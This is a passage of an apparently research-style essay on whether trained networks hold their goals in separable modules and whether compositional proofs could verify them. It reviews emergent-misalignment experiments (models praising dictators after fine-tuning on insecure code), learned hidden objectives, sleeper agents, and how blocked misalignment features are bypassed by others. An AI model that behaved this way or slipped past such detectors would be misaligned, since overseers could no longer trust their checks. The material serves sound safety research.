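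Another explanation for modules is a penalty on connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson reported in 2013 that networks evolved modules for the same eight-pixel task, even with a fixed goal, once connections were penalised. The modular networks also adapted faster when the goal changed. For trained networks, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) added a connection penalty to agents that learn to move around simple game worlds, and the agents developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. Performance collapsed when the penalty was too high. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) also attributes modules to a penalty, in this case one that pushes weights towards zero.

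Connection costs do not always determine how modular a network becomes. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports that when networks evolved to predict chaotic systems, the need for accurate prediction set the range of modularity, and connection costs fell only within that range. The kind of penalty that produces modules when modularity is measured by function also made Filan and colleagues' fully connected digit networks much less clusterable than shuffled copies of them.

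Some pressures towards modularity act on neurons' activity instead of their connections. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) trained networks to report both what an object is and where it is. When activity had to be non-negative and was penalised for the energy it used, separate neurons handled the two questions. Without these constraints, each neuron responded to a mixture of both. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found that networks reach non-modular solutions to modular tasks if their neurons are noiseless or have noise of a constant size. A penalty that imitates the noise in real neurons, which grows with activity, makes the networks modular.

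Little of this applies directly to large language models. Their connections have no physical length to minimize, and developers don't normally prune a model while it trains. The models train on an enormous variety of tasks, but these are mixed together rather than presented as one goal that keeps changing. The paper on noise reports that standard training of large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that networks tend to develop explicit modules when their representations have few effective dimensions, and may not need modules when their representations have many. These accounts give little reason to expect the selective language neurons that ablation has revealed, so they probably omit at least one cause of modularity in language models.

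### Separable skills and separable goals

These experiments mostly separate skills, such as grammar or physical reasoning, or features of the input, such as motion and style. A model could have separate neurons for language and for physical reasoning but a tendency to flatter people that depends on both sets. Similarly, the game-playing agents need both their horizontal and vertical modules to reach a target that is up and to the right, so neither module alone contains that goal.

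Testing for a separable goal would take a different double dissociation. In a simulated investment fund, for example, one ablation would have to change which stocks the model tries to buy without making it a worse trader, and another would have to make it a worse trader without changing which stocks it tries to buy. This is hard to score by accuracy, since a model that can no longer trade well and a model that no longer aims for profit may both lose money. The studies above did not run this test, although other researchers have looked for directions in a model's activations that are linked to misbehaviour. A proof would also require the decomposition to preserve the model's behaviour on every input the proof covers.

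A goal may still be hard to interpret even when it is represented in a separate module. In his thesis, Filan studied networks trained only to predict the reward in CoinRun, a game in which a character tries to reach a coin. These networks did well on ordinary tests but badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar scenes. Using interpretability tools, Filan found that the networks did not represent the relevant features adequately, but he could not clearly determine what they computed instead or what they treated as rewarding.

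## Where goals and dispositions sit in trained models

Experiments on skills such as grammar cannot settle whether a trained network's motivations are in a separable part. Researchers have also looked for goals directly, by reading what a model's activations and weights encode, and by giving a model a bad disposition and tracing where in the network it is. How to interpret these results depends partly on what it means for a network to have a goal, and people who study this disagree.

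### Objectives, drives and descriptions

Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training might produce a network that runs its own search. Such a network would score possible actions or plans against an objective represented inside it and act on the best one. This objective could differ from the training objective, as long as the two mostly agreed on the training examples. The network would resemble the modular agent with a utility function, except that nobody would know where the objective was or how the network encoded it. If trained models are like this, some identifiable part of them may well encode their motivations.

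Supporters of shard theory, which compares AI training with the way people learn during their lives, think a trained model has many desires, each active only in certain contexts. Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, explained his views in 2023 on Filan's podcast, AXRP.

Pope thinks people's values affect both which plans occur to them and how they compare those plans. Someone whose mother is in a burning building first thinks of firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that threw her body clear would also get her out, but it doesn't come to mind. If an AI's values work this way, finding the part that scores plans would reveal only some of its values. The rest would be in whatever proposes the plans, which could draw on almost anything the model has learned.

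Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goals are only our description of behaviour. Their example is a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese or just food, and it might or might not settle for cheese it can only eat tomorrow. Several descriptions fit everything the mouse has done, so in their view a measurement of its goals shows only how well one description fits. Looking inside the mouse may not help, because if it is only searching for something yellow, whether it is seeking cheese depends partly on its surroundings.

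Much of this is compatible with verification. Whether an agent ever buys shares in a coal company doesn't depend on how we describe its motives. But the yellow cheese example is a problem for anyone who hopes to verify a goal by inspecting one part of a system. If that part represents only "yellow", the proof has to assume that the yellow things in the environment are cheese.

### Reading a map and a plan from activations

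*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of a model's behaviour with readings of its activations. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, received a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and had to reach the goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

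The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, it always reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. That fits shard theory's claim that desires depend on context, but results from a single distracting object are weak evidence for a general theory.

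Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. One kind of probe predicted what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the activations of a middle layer. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right about 76% of the time and a linear one only 39%, so a weighted sum of activations is not enough to recover the map. The nonlinear probe usually found the goal but labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

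Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned about the problem and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Although reasoning made the next move easier to predict, it reduced the map probe's accuracy from 75% to 60%.

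The decoded maps help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, as if the model were heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. A test of behaviour alone would have counted these moves as evidence that the model didn't have the goal.

However, finding where a model represents the goal square does not show where its tendency to go there is located, since a model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent its position. Arghal and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments in which they copied in activations from a run with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they copied activations at every layer at once. Copying them at a single layer, at the kind of positions the probes had read, had no effect.

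### Reading a task from weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's task from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear classifiers, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds were in different places. Linear and nonlinear probes, given a classifier's raw weights, identified its task no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal, but they acknowledge that the result might be due to the kind of probe they used.

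A probe can fail to identify a network's task even when the weights fully determine it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. One task is to keep the sign of the input, and the other is to flip it. Depending on the random starting weights, training to keep the sign might end at (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and training to flip it at (2, −3) or (−2, 3). No weighted sum of a and b separates the two tasks, but the product of a and b is always positive for the first task and negative for the second. Running the network on a single input also identifies the task. A nonlinear probe could learn to multiply the two weights, but for a network with many weights, it might need far more than 1,000 examples to learn the equivalent.

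The weights may also fail to determine the task. If one boundary happens to separate both pairs of clouds, two networks could learn different tasks and still have identical weights. This need not worry a verifier, because the two networks would behave identically on every input.

So the experiment suggests that a probe trained on some networks may fail on others that started from different random weights. It is weak evidence about verification, which examines one network at a time and can use what we know about how that network's weights combine. It is also weak evidence about goals in any rich sense, because these classifiers sort points and don't choose between plans.

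### Detecting, changing and containing

Experiments like these can support three claims that people often run together:

- A disposition can be **detected** at a place if a reading taken there predicts it.
- It can be **changed** from a place if altering that place alters the disposition.
- A place **contains** a disposition if the state of that place settles whether the system has it, whatever happens in the rest of the system.

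In the room with the heater and the cooler, a thermometer on the wall measures the resting temperature, and adjusting the heater changes it. But the heater doesn't contain the resting temperature. Someone who inspected only the heater couldn't tell whether the room would settle at 20 degrees or 22, because that depends on whether there is a cooler.

Verifying a goal property by inspecting one part of a system requires containment, meaning that nothing outside the part can produce or suppress the behaviour. Without containment, a proof about the part would not establish what the whole system does. In the grid experiments, a single layer was enough to detect the goal's position, but copying single layers did not change the model's moves.

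### A shared direction for misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broad misbehaviour, is the best-studied test of whether a disposition has a location. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

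Later experiments mostly train models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Another language model usually grades the answers, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is harmful but coherent. Misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions and the grader, so they can be usefully compared only within one study. These experiments suit our question because the experimenters create the disposition themselves and can compare the model with a copy that lacks it.

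Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions for misalignment in their activations. They computed the direction at each layer by subtracting the average activations during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. The models' directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). According to Nadaf's summary, removing the direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in models trained on other data.

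In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad advice. For each copy, they took the output of each of 368 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and copied it into the original model. They then ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the top fives had been picked at random, the chance that all three shared even one head would have been below 0.1%.

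They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output that the original model would have produced:

| Bad advice | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Each figure for the top five heads comes from 144 answers to only nine questions, but in every model, replacing these heads had a larger effect than replacing any of ten random sets from the same layers. Between a quarter and three-fifths of the misaligned answers remained after the top five were replaced. Changing a handful of heads can therefore change the disposition, but the disposition is not confined to them.

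Nadaf looked for a misaligned disposition in a 14-billion-weight model before fine-tuning it. He had the model read the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, including code. These subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. When he added the subspace to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

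This is close to what one would expect if the subspace contained the disposition. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. He could not tell whether the rest used other routes or removal was just less effective at that stage. Editing the subspace out of the weights that write to it worked even worse. Bringing the misbehaviour back took no larger a dose of the injected direction than before, and about 97% of the cleared subspace had formed again.

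The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, rather than a separate tendency to misbehave. His results come from one model and may not hold for others.

### Directions that depend on the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the shared direction is general, using larger models and a wider range of training data. In Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter model, training on medical and on financial advice gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. But the direction from insecure code had a similarity of only 0.18 to the financial one and −0.04 to the medical one. Presentation mattered as well as content. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, the resulting direction in a Qwen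 model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice.

The experimenters then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. The experiment doesn't show why, but a similar increase would occur if one influence on the model encouraged misbehaviour, another restrained it, and the experimenters removed the restraint.

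Nadaf cites another intervention that backfired. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model's activations away from a misaligned persona during training, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the push. They also found that removing the persona's direction from the activations instead reduced misalignment. Someone who can change a disposition by intervening at a particular place in a model may therefore still be unable to predict whether the intervention will strengthen or weaken it.

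Li and colleagues offer a different account of why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. For each of 12 combinations of model and training data, they used the original model to measure how far a question's activations were from those of the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model tended to behave worse on the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona.

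That is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's results, since he found his subspace by prompting a model to play a reckless character. Both could be right if fine-tuning uses a shared persona and also adds changes that depend on the data. Nadaf's subspace could then be necessary for misalignment to form without determining which questions trigger it.

Some misbehaviour doesn't use the shared direction. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its own context, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about mobile app users' private data. Across the four models, the rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%. Training on choosing farm animals by sex likewise led to unfair answers about men and women. Yet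 the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

Bakman and colleagues found a direction for each kind of misbehaviour, and these directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one, but fifty good examples about privacy returned the privacy problem to its original level. An inspector who checked only for a known misalignment direction could therefore pass a model with several bad dispositions, each with its own direction.

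### Misbehaviour that returned

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent misbehaviour by blocking a few features in one layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. At layer 20 of a 32-layer Llama model, they looked for features that caused misbehaviour when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in a misaligned copy. They chose 20 features, then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice with a penalty for moving any of them in the misaligned direction.

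Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised selected features during training, which at one penalty strength reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice almost as well as they did without the penalty, and the share of incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points. Penalising random features did not work, while penalising features found using financial advice also worked for the other subjects, so these features were clearly involved in the disposition.

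These results came after one pass through the training data. With more passes, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so it did not depend on those layers learning to get around the block. The autoencoder still described the layer's activations well, which counts against the possibility that the features had changed in meaning.

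The misbehaviour seems to have returned through other features. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model whose misbehaviour had returned, they found new features at layer 20 that could also control it. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training. When they instead replaced the whole state of layer 20 with the original model's state for every generated token, the misbehaviour disappeared. The signal for it was therefore present by layer 20, but outside the 20 features that had seemed to control it.

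An inspector who confirmed that those 20 features were quiet would have judged the model almost correctly after one training pass but wrongly after further training. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return after a second pass when he removed his subspace completely instead of penalising it, so whether it returns may depend on how thorough the block is. Neither experiment shows what would happen over a long series of different training runs.

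### How robust the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model, so its apparent resistance had been an artefact of answer length.

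They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction in which training moves the weights, which earlier researchers had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. The turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though the model's behaviour changed again. A detector needs only to correlate reliably with misalignment, and this result is evidence that the turn does not.

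Nadaf had trouble reproducing part of the original result. In his fine-tunes, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Adding an educational explanation to the same code should have reduced that rate, but it was 4.5% to 8%. He also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment mostly does not appear in openly available models.

The effect appears in many experiments, but it depends on the model, the training method and the format of the examples. A location found in one model may not exist in another. Li and colleagues also found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question made the scores for how evil the answers were vary by more than 50 points out of 100. A probe that works on the original wording could easily fail on such variants, as some of theirs did.

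### Training a good character

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied how far good dispositions spread in older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Training the models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas, although advising someone is quite different from being in the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

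Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often fails to generalise well, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations.

If a model used one representation of its character in every situation, changing that representation in one situation should change the model's behaviour in all of them. The training on giving advice had somewhat this effect, whereas the training on cases like the test produced something closer to a habit. A model may well have both kinds of disposition, so a verifier who found a central representation of good character would still have to show that no local habit could override it.

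### What containment would take

A part of a model can contain a disposition simply because it is large. All the information that the Llama model's later layers receive about a new token passes through the state of layer 20, so it is not surprising that replacing that whole state removed the misbehaviour. But the state consists of thousands of numbers, which also carry everything else the later layers use. Locating a disposition makes verification easier only if the location is small or simple enough for someone to prove something about it.

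To show that a disposition is confined to one place in a network, one would have to prove that the rest of the network cannot produce the behaviour on any input while that place is in a safe state. None of the smaller places in these experiments meets that standard. Removing the direction that Soligo and colleagues found eliminated almost all the misaligned answers from one model, but they tested this only on a sample of questions.

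Having a central location is also in tension with having weak links. Nadaf's subspace affects answers about medicine, finance and code alike, so it interacts strongly with much of the network. Even if it contained the disposition, it would not be a module in Simon's sense. It might still be a narrow interface, since a verifier would need to track only a few numbers for each token. That could be enough for a proof if the rest of the network affected the disposition only through those numbers.

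These tests have therefore not refuted the premise that no weakly interacting part carries a trained network's motivations, but nobody has proved it. The experiments searched for single directions, small subspaces and short lists of heads or features, so they could have missed a larger or more complicated part. They also studied dispositions that a brief fine-tune had added to models with at most 32 billion weights. Motivations that form throughout a much larger model's training could be more concentrated or more spread out than these.

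## Proving properties of a whole from its parts

The argument against verification has two premises about proofs. The first is that tractable proofs about large systems work by combining proofs about their parts. The second is that such proofs combine only if the parts interact weakly. But a standard rule in computer science for combining proofs about parts includes no condition on how strongly the parts interact.

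### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose part 1 has property P whenever assumption A holds for the signals it receives, and part 2, which sends those signals, ensures A. Then the two parts together have P. For example, if a pump runs safely on any supply between 220 and 240 volts, and a power unit always supplies a voltage in that range, then the pump runs safely on that power unit. The pump depends completely on the power unit, but only the voltage range matters for the pump's safety, so an engineer can check the two separately.

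When two parts affect each other, the reasoning looks circular, because each part behaves well only if the other does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a version of the assume-guarantee rule that allows feedback. For each part, one proves that if its state is safe now and its input meets the part's assumption, its next state is safe too. One also proves that whenever its state is safe, its output meets the part's guarantee. Then one checks that, given how the parts are connected, their guarantees and any assumption about the outside world together imply each part's assumption. If every part starts in a safe state, the whole system stays safe forever, because each step relies only on the step before it.

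The pair of numbers from the discussion of closed levels is a counterexample to the premise that proofs about parts combine only if the parts interact weakly. At each step, x becomes 0.5x + 0.4y and y becomes 0.4x + 0.5y, so each number depends on the other almost as much as on itself. Suppose both start between −1 and 1. As long as y stays in that range, x does too, because the next x is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in size. The same holds for y as long as x stays in range. Both numbers therefore stay between −1 and 1 forever.

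Suppose the numbers change slightly, so that x becomes 0.5x − 0.6y and y becomes 0.6x + 0.5y. This pair also shrinks towards zero from any starting point, since x² + y² falls to 61% of its previous value at every step. But separate limits on x and y can't prove it. To keep x within ±a and y within ±b, the formula for x requires b to be at most 0.83a, while the formula for y requires it to be at least 1.2a, and both can't hold. The proof needs a statement about x and y together, which in a system of two numbers means a statement about the whole system.

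Strong coupling therefore leaves the rule valid but can make the assumption A as complicated as the system itself. In a system of ten parts with ten states each, checking every part separately takes 10 × 10 = 100 checks, while checking every combination of states takes 10^10, or ten billion. If each part can also receive any of five signals, separate checking takes 500 checks. But if the right assumption about each part's input has to include the exact state of all nine other parts, each part needs ten billion checks. The total is then 100 billion, ten times as many as for the whole system at once, so checking the parts separately would be slower.

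Capucci and Myers also have a rule for proving that a system stays safe without dividing it into parts. If a coarser machine exactly tracks a detailed one, a proof that the coarser machine stays safe carries over to the detailed one. The earlier proof about the ring of cells is an example, with "odd" and "even" as the coarser machine's two states. A tractable proof about a large system therefore doesn't always have to combine proofs about its parts.

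### Cutting a network between its layers

In a typical neural network, every layer depends on the whole of the layer before it. However, signals run in only one direction, so the activations at a cut between two layers contain everything the later layers receive from the earlier ones. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) uses this to verify networks that were too large for existing programs. Its assumption A is a range of values for each neuron at the cut.

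The difficulty is finding ranges for the values passed between the parts that are wide enough to hold for every input and narrow enough to prove the property. In one worked example, a network has one input between −2 and 2 and another between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that its first output is always larger than its second. Two neurons connect the first half of the network to the second. A rough calculation guarantees that these neurons stay within ±5 and ±10, but those ranges are too wide to prove anything useful about the second half. Sampled inputs produce values within ±2 and ±4, but other inputs might produce values outside those ranges. The program then tries ranges in between, ±3 and ±5. It cannot prove that these hold for the first half, but the failed attempt shows how much wider they have to be. The new ranges, ±4 and ±7, hold for the first half and are narrow enough to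 prove the property using the second half.

This method proved 95 of 140 properties across seven networks. The better of two leading verifiers that treat a network as one piece proved 14, and both verifiers often ran out of memory. The largest network had 110 layers. The method cut it into three pieces and proved 13 of its 20 properties.

All the properties in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* are local. Each states that small changes to one particular image cannot change the network's answer, or cannot change it by much, so a proof for one image gives no guarantee about another. Starting from a small region also keeps the ranges of values at the cuts far narrower than they would be if the inputs were unrestricted.

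Engineers can also put the boundaries around a large model instead of inside it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as robots that use large general-purpose models, proposes contracts at these boundaries. A perception component might guarantee that its error stays below a limit, and a planner might guarantee that its plans meet certain constraints as long as it does. Like earlier contract methods, this approach leaves open how to verify motivations that arise inside a single large network.

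### The largest of four numbers

A proof that an AI keeps its goal on all inputs is a global proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment with global proofs. It used 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and one attention head. On average, the models answered correctly on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs.

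Gross and colleagues first worked out how one of the models picks the largest number in its input. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next lower number, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to that attention. The model therefore nearly always outputs the largest number. Another path runs directly from the last number in the input to the output, but it has little effect.

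They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. Each consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that the minimum is correct whatever the weights are. The length of a proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

| Proof | What it uses | Accuracy proved | Operations |
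|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, since it runs the model on every input | 99.92% | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) |
| Circuit structure | The division into attention, copying and the direct path | 95.3% | 2^25 (about 34 million) |
| Shorter proof | Also how these pieces work | 70.2% | 2^21 (about 2 million) |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. Only the accuracy that someone can prove goes down.

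The proof from the circuit structure relies on the fact that if a model with one attention head is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. To cover the input 7, 3, 9, 5, for example, it is enough to check inputs such as 7, 7, 9, 5 and 3, 3, 9, 5, which have the same largest and last numbers but only one other number. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers, however many numbers are in the input. To check a model that finds the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would have to run about 10^36 inputs, while this proof would take about 25 times as many operations as it does for four numbers.

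The proof is short because the attention and copying circuits combine in a simple, known way, not because the links between them are weak. The circuits are useless without each other, and together they determine nearly all of the output.

Because the program accepts any weights, Gross and colleagues could work out a strategy on one model and run it on all 151. The accuracy proved from the circuit structure had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across the models. The program would be useful for checking stability under further training. Each proof covers only one set of weights, but anyone could rerun the program on the new weights after each round of training. If training had changed how the network worked, the program would prove a lower accuracy, but the proof would still be valid.

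### Why shorter proofs prove less

The shorter proofs save work by considering the worst case for each piece of the network separately. Suppose one piece adds y to the output and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 1. Together they always contribute 0. But a proof that considers them separately doesn't use the fact that y is the same number in both. The worst case is 0 for the first piece and −1 for the second, so the proof can guarantee only that their combined contribution is at least −1.

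Gross and colleagues recovered some of this information by moving most of the variation due to the shared number into one of the two pieces before considering them separately. Without this trick, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%. A second trick tightens the limits on terms that the explanation omits. In one strategy, it raised the proven accuracy from about 0.0003% to 63%. The proofs thus depend heavily on knowing how the pieces of the network are related, including relations that barely affect its performance.

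Leftover terms are a general problem, because every explanation of a network leaves something out. In the matrix that determines attention in these models, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Someone testing the explanation could remove the remaining patterns and see if the answers change, but a proof has to account for them on every input. If nobody knows how the leftovers from different parts of the network combine, the proof has to assume they combine in the most harmful way.

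Suppose there are 100 leftover errors of 0.01 each. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 1. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. If the network gives a wrong answer when the total exceeds 0.5, the worst-case calculation can't prove that its answer is right, even though independent errors would almost never add up to that much. Assuming independence would justify using the smaller figure, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof.

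Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten the proof further by simplifying three of the attention matrices separately, instead of simplifying their product. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst possible combination of the three errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, which amounts to examining the parts jointly.

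Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper on compact proofs, bounds this growth with a constant K for each layer, the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The error after a layer is then at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer adds. If every layer adds 0.01 and K is 2, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error one layer adds. If K is 0.5, the bound stays below 0.02 for any number of layers. Training affects K, so whether worst-case proofs are possible for deep networks depends partly on how the networks are trained.

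Jason Gross gave another example in episode 40 of AXRP (2025). In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a network can store many features along them with little interference. As far as anyone knows, proving that a given set of directions is nearly perpendicular essentially requires checking every pair, or about five billion pairs for 100,000 features. If the directions followed a systematic rule, a short proof could cover all of them.

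Gross suggested fine-tuning networks to suppress noise that serves no function, and rearranging parts that work only on average so that they work systematically. He said he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. That is a reason to keep trying, but the largest network in his experiments had one layer, so he had seen little of how deep networks behave.

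### Later compact proofs

Compact proofs turned out to be useful for judging explanations. Two research teams had studied small networks that learned group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of cards, and given conflicting accounts of how the networks worked. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a third account and turned all three into proofs. The new account's proofs were shorter and guaranteed higher accuracy for the networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science. They found compact proofs promising because the method considers many of the qualities that make an explanation good.

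Nonlinear layers are harder to explain than attention. Gross and colleagues had avoided them, and Gross said on AXRP that they seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after ten is three. Earlier explanations had treated the nonlinear layer as a black box. The paper explains that the layer approximates an integral by summing the contributions of many neurons, as one might estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

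These networks were all trained on tasks with exact answers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* instead studied a language model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million weights and writes simple stories. The proof starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once. If its features never interacted, one could calculate the effect of each separately and add up the results. To the extent that they interact, the sum is wrong, and the proof counts the difference as error.

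This makes the premise about weak interaction measurable. Strong interaction between features weakens the proof's guarantee without making the proof invalid. For the language model as a whole, the errors were so large that the proof guaranteed nothing, though it did guarantee something within a single nonlinear layer. Even a successful proof would have covered only the model's performance on its training data.

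A different description of the same model can reduce the interactions. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total size of the features' signals. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% while describing the model almost as accurately, and to 80% with a 20% larger error. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's contribution to the model's performance with the penalty, compared with 10% without the penalty. As in the work on subspaces, the model looks more modular in better coordinates. But the paper concludes that its method is not yet practical for large models, and leading models can have thousands of times as many weights as this one.

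The paper also reports early results showing significant interactions between features in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. If this is typical, proofs that add up the effects of separate features may be weakest for the models that most need checking.

### Whether a network can be divided at all

Any ordinary network can be cut between layers. Dividing a network by function is more ambitious. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines when this succeeds for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into classes. Under this definition, a classifier is decomposable if it can be replaced with a set of smaller components that meet a contract with two conditions.

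One condition is that the components together give the same answers as the original near its decision boundaries, where a tiny change to the input would change the answer. Lee and colleagues tested agreement there because two classifiers can be equally accurate overall and still have different boundaries. They used the 20% of inputs on which the original's top two scores were closest, and allowed disagreement on at most 10% of those.

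The components must also differ from each other. No two may share more than half of the units they use between them, and each must be at least 30% smaller than the original network. Otherwise, copying the whole network several times would meet the first condition.

Lee and colleagues looked for such components by making one copy of the network for each class and training a mask for each copy that switched off half of its units. Each copy scores only its own class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The table gives results for BERT-small, a language model, including one for Wanda, an existing method for removing unimportant weights.

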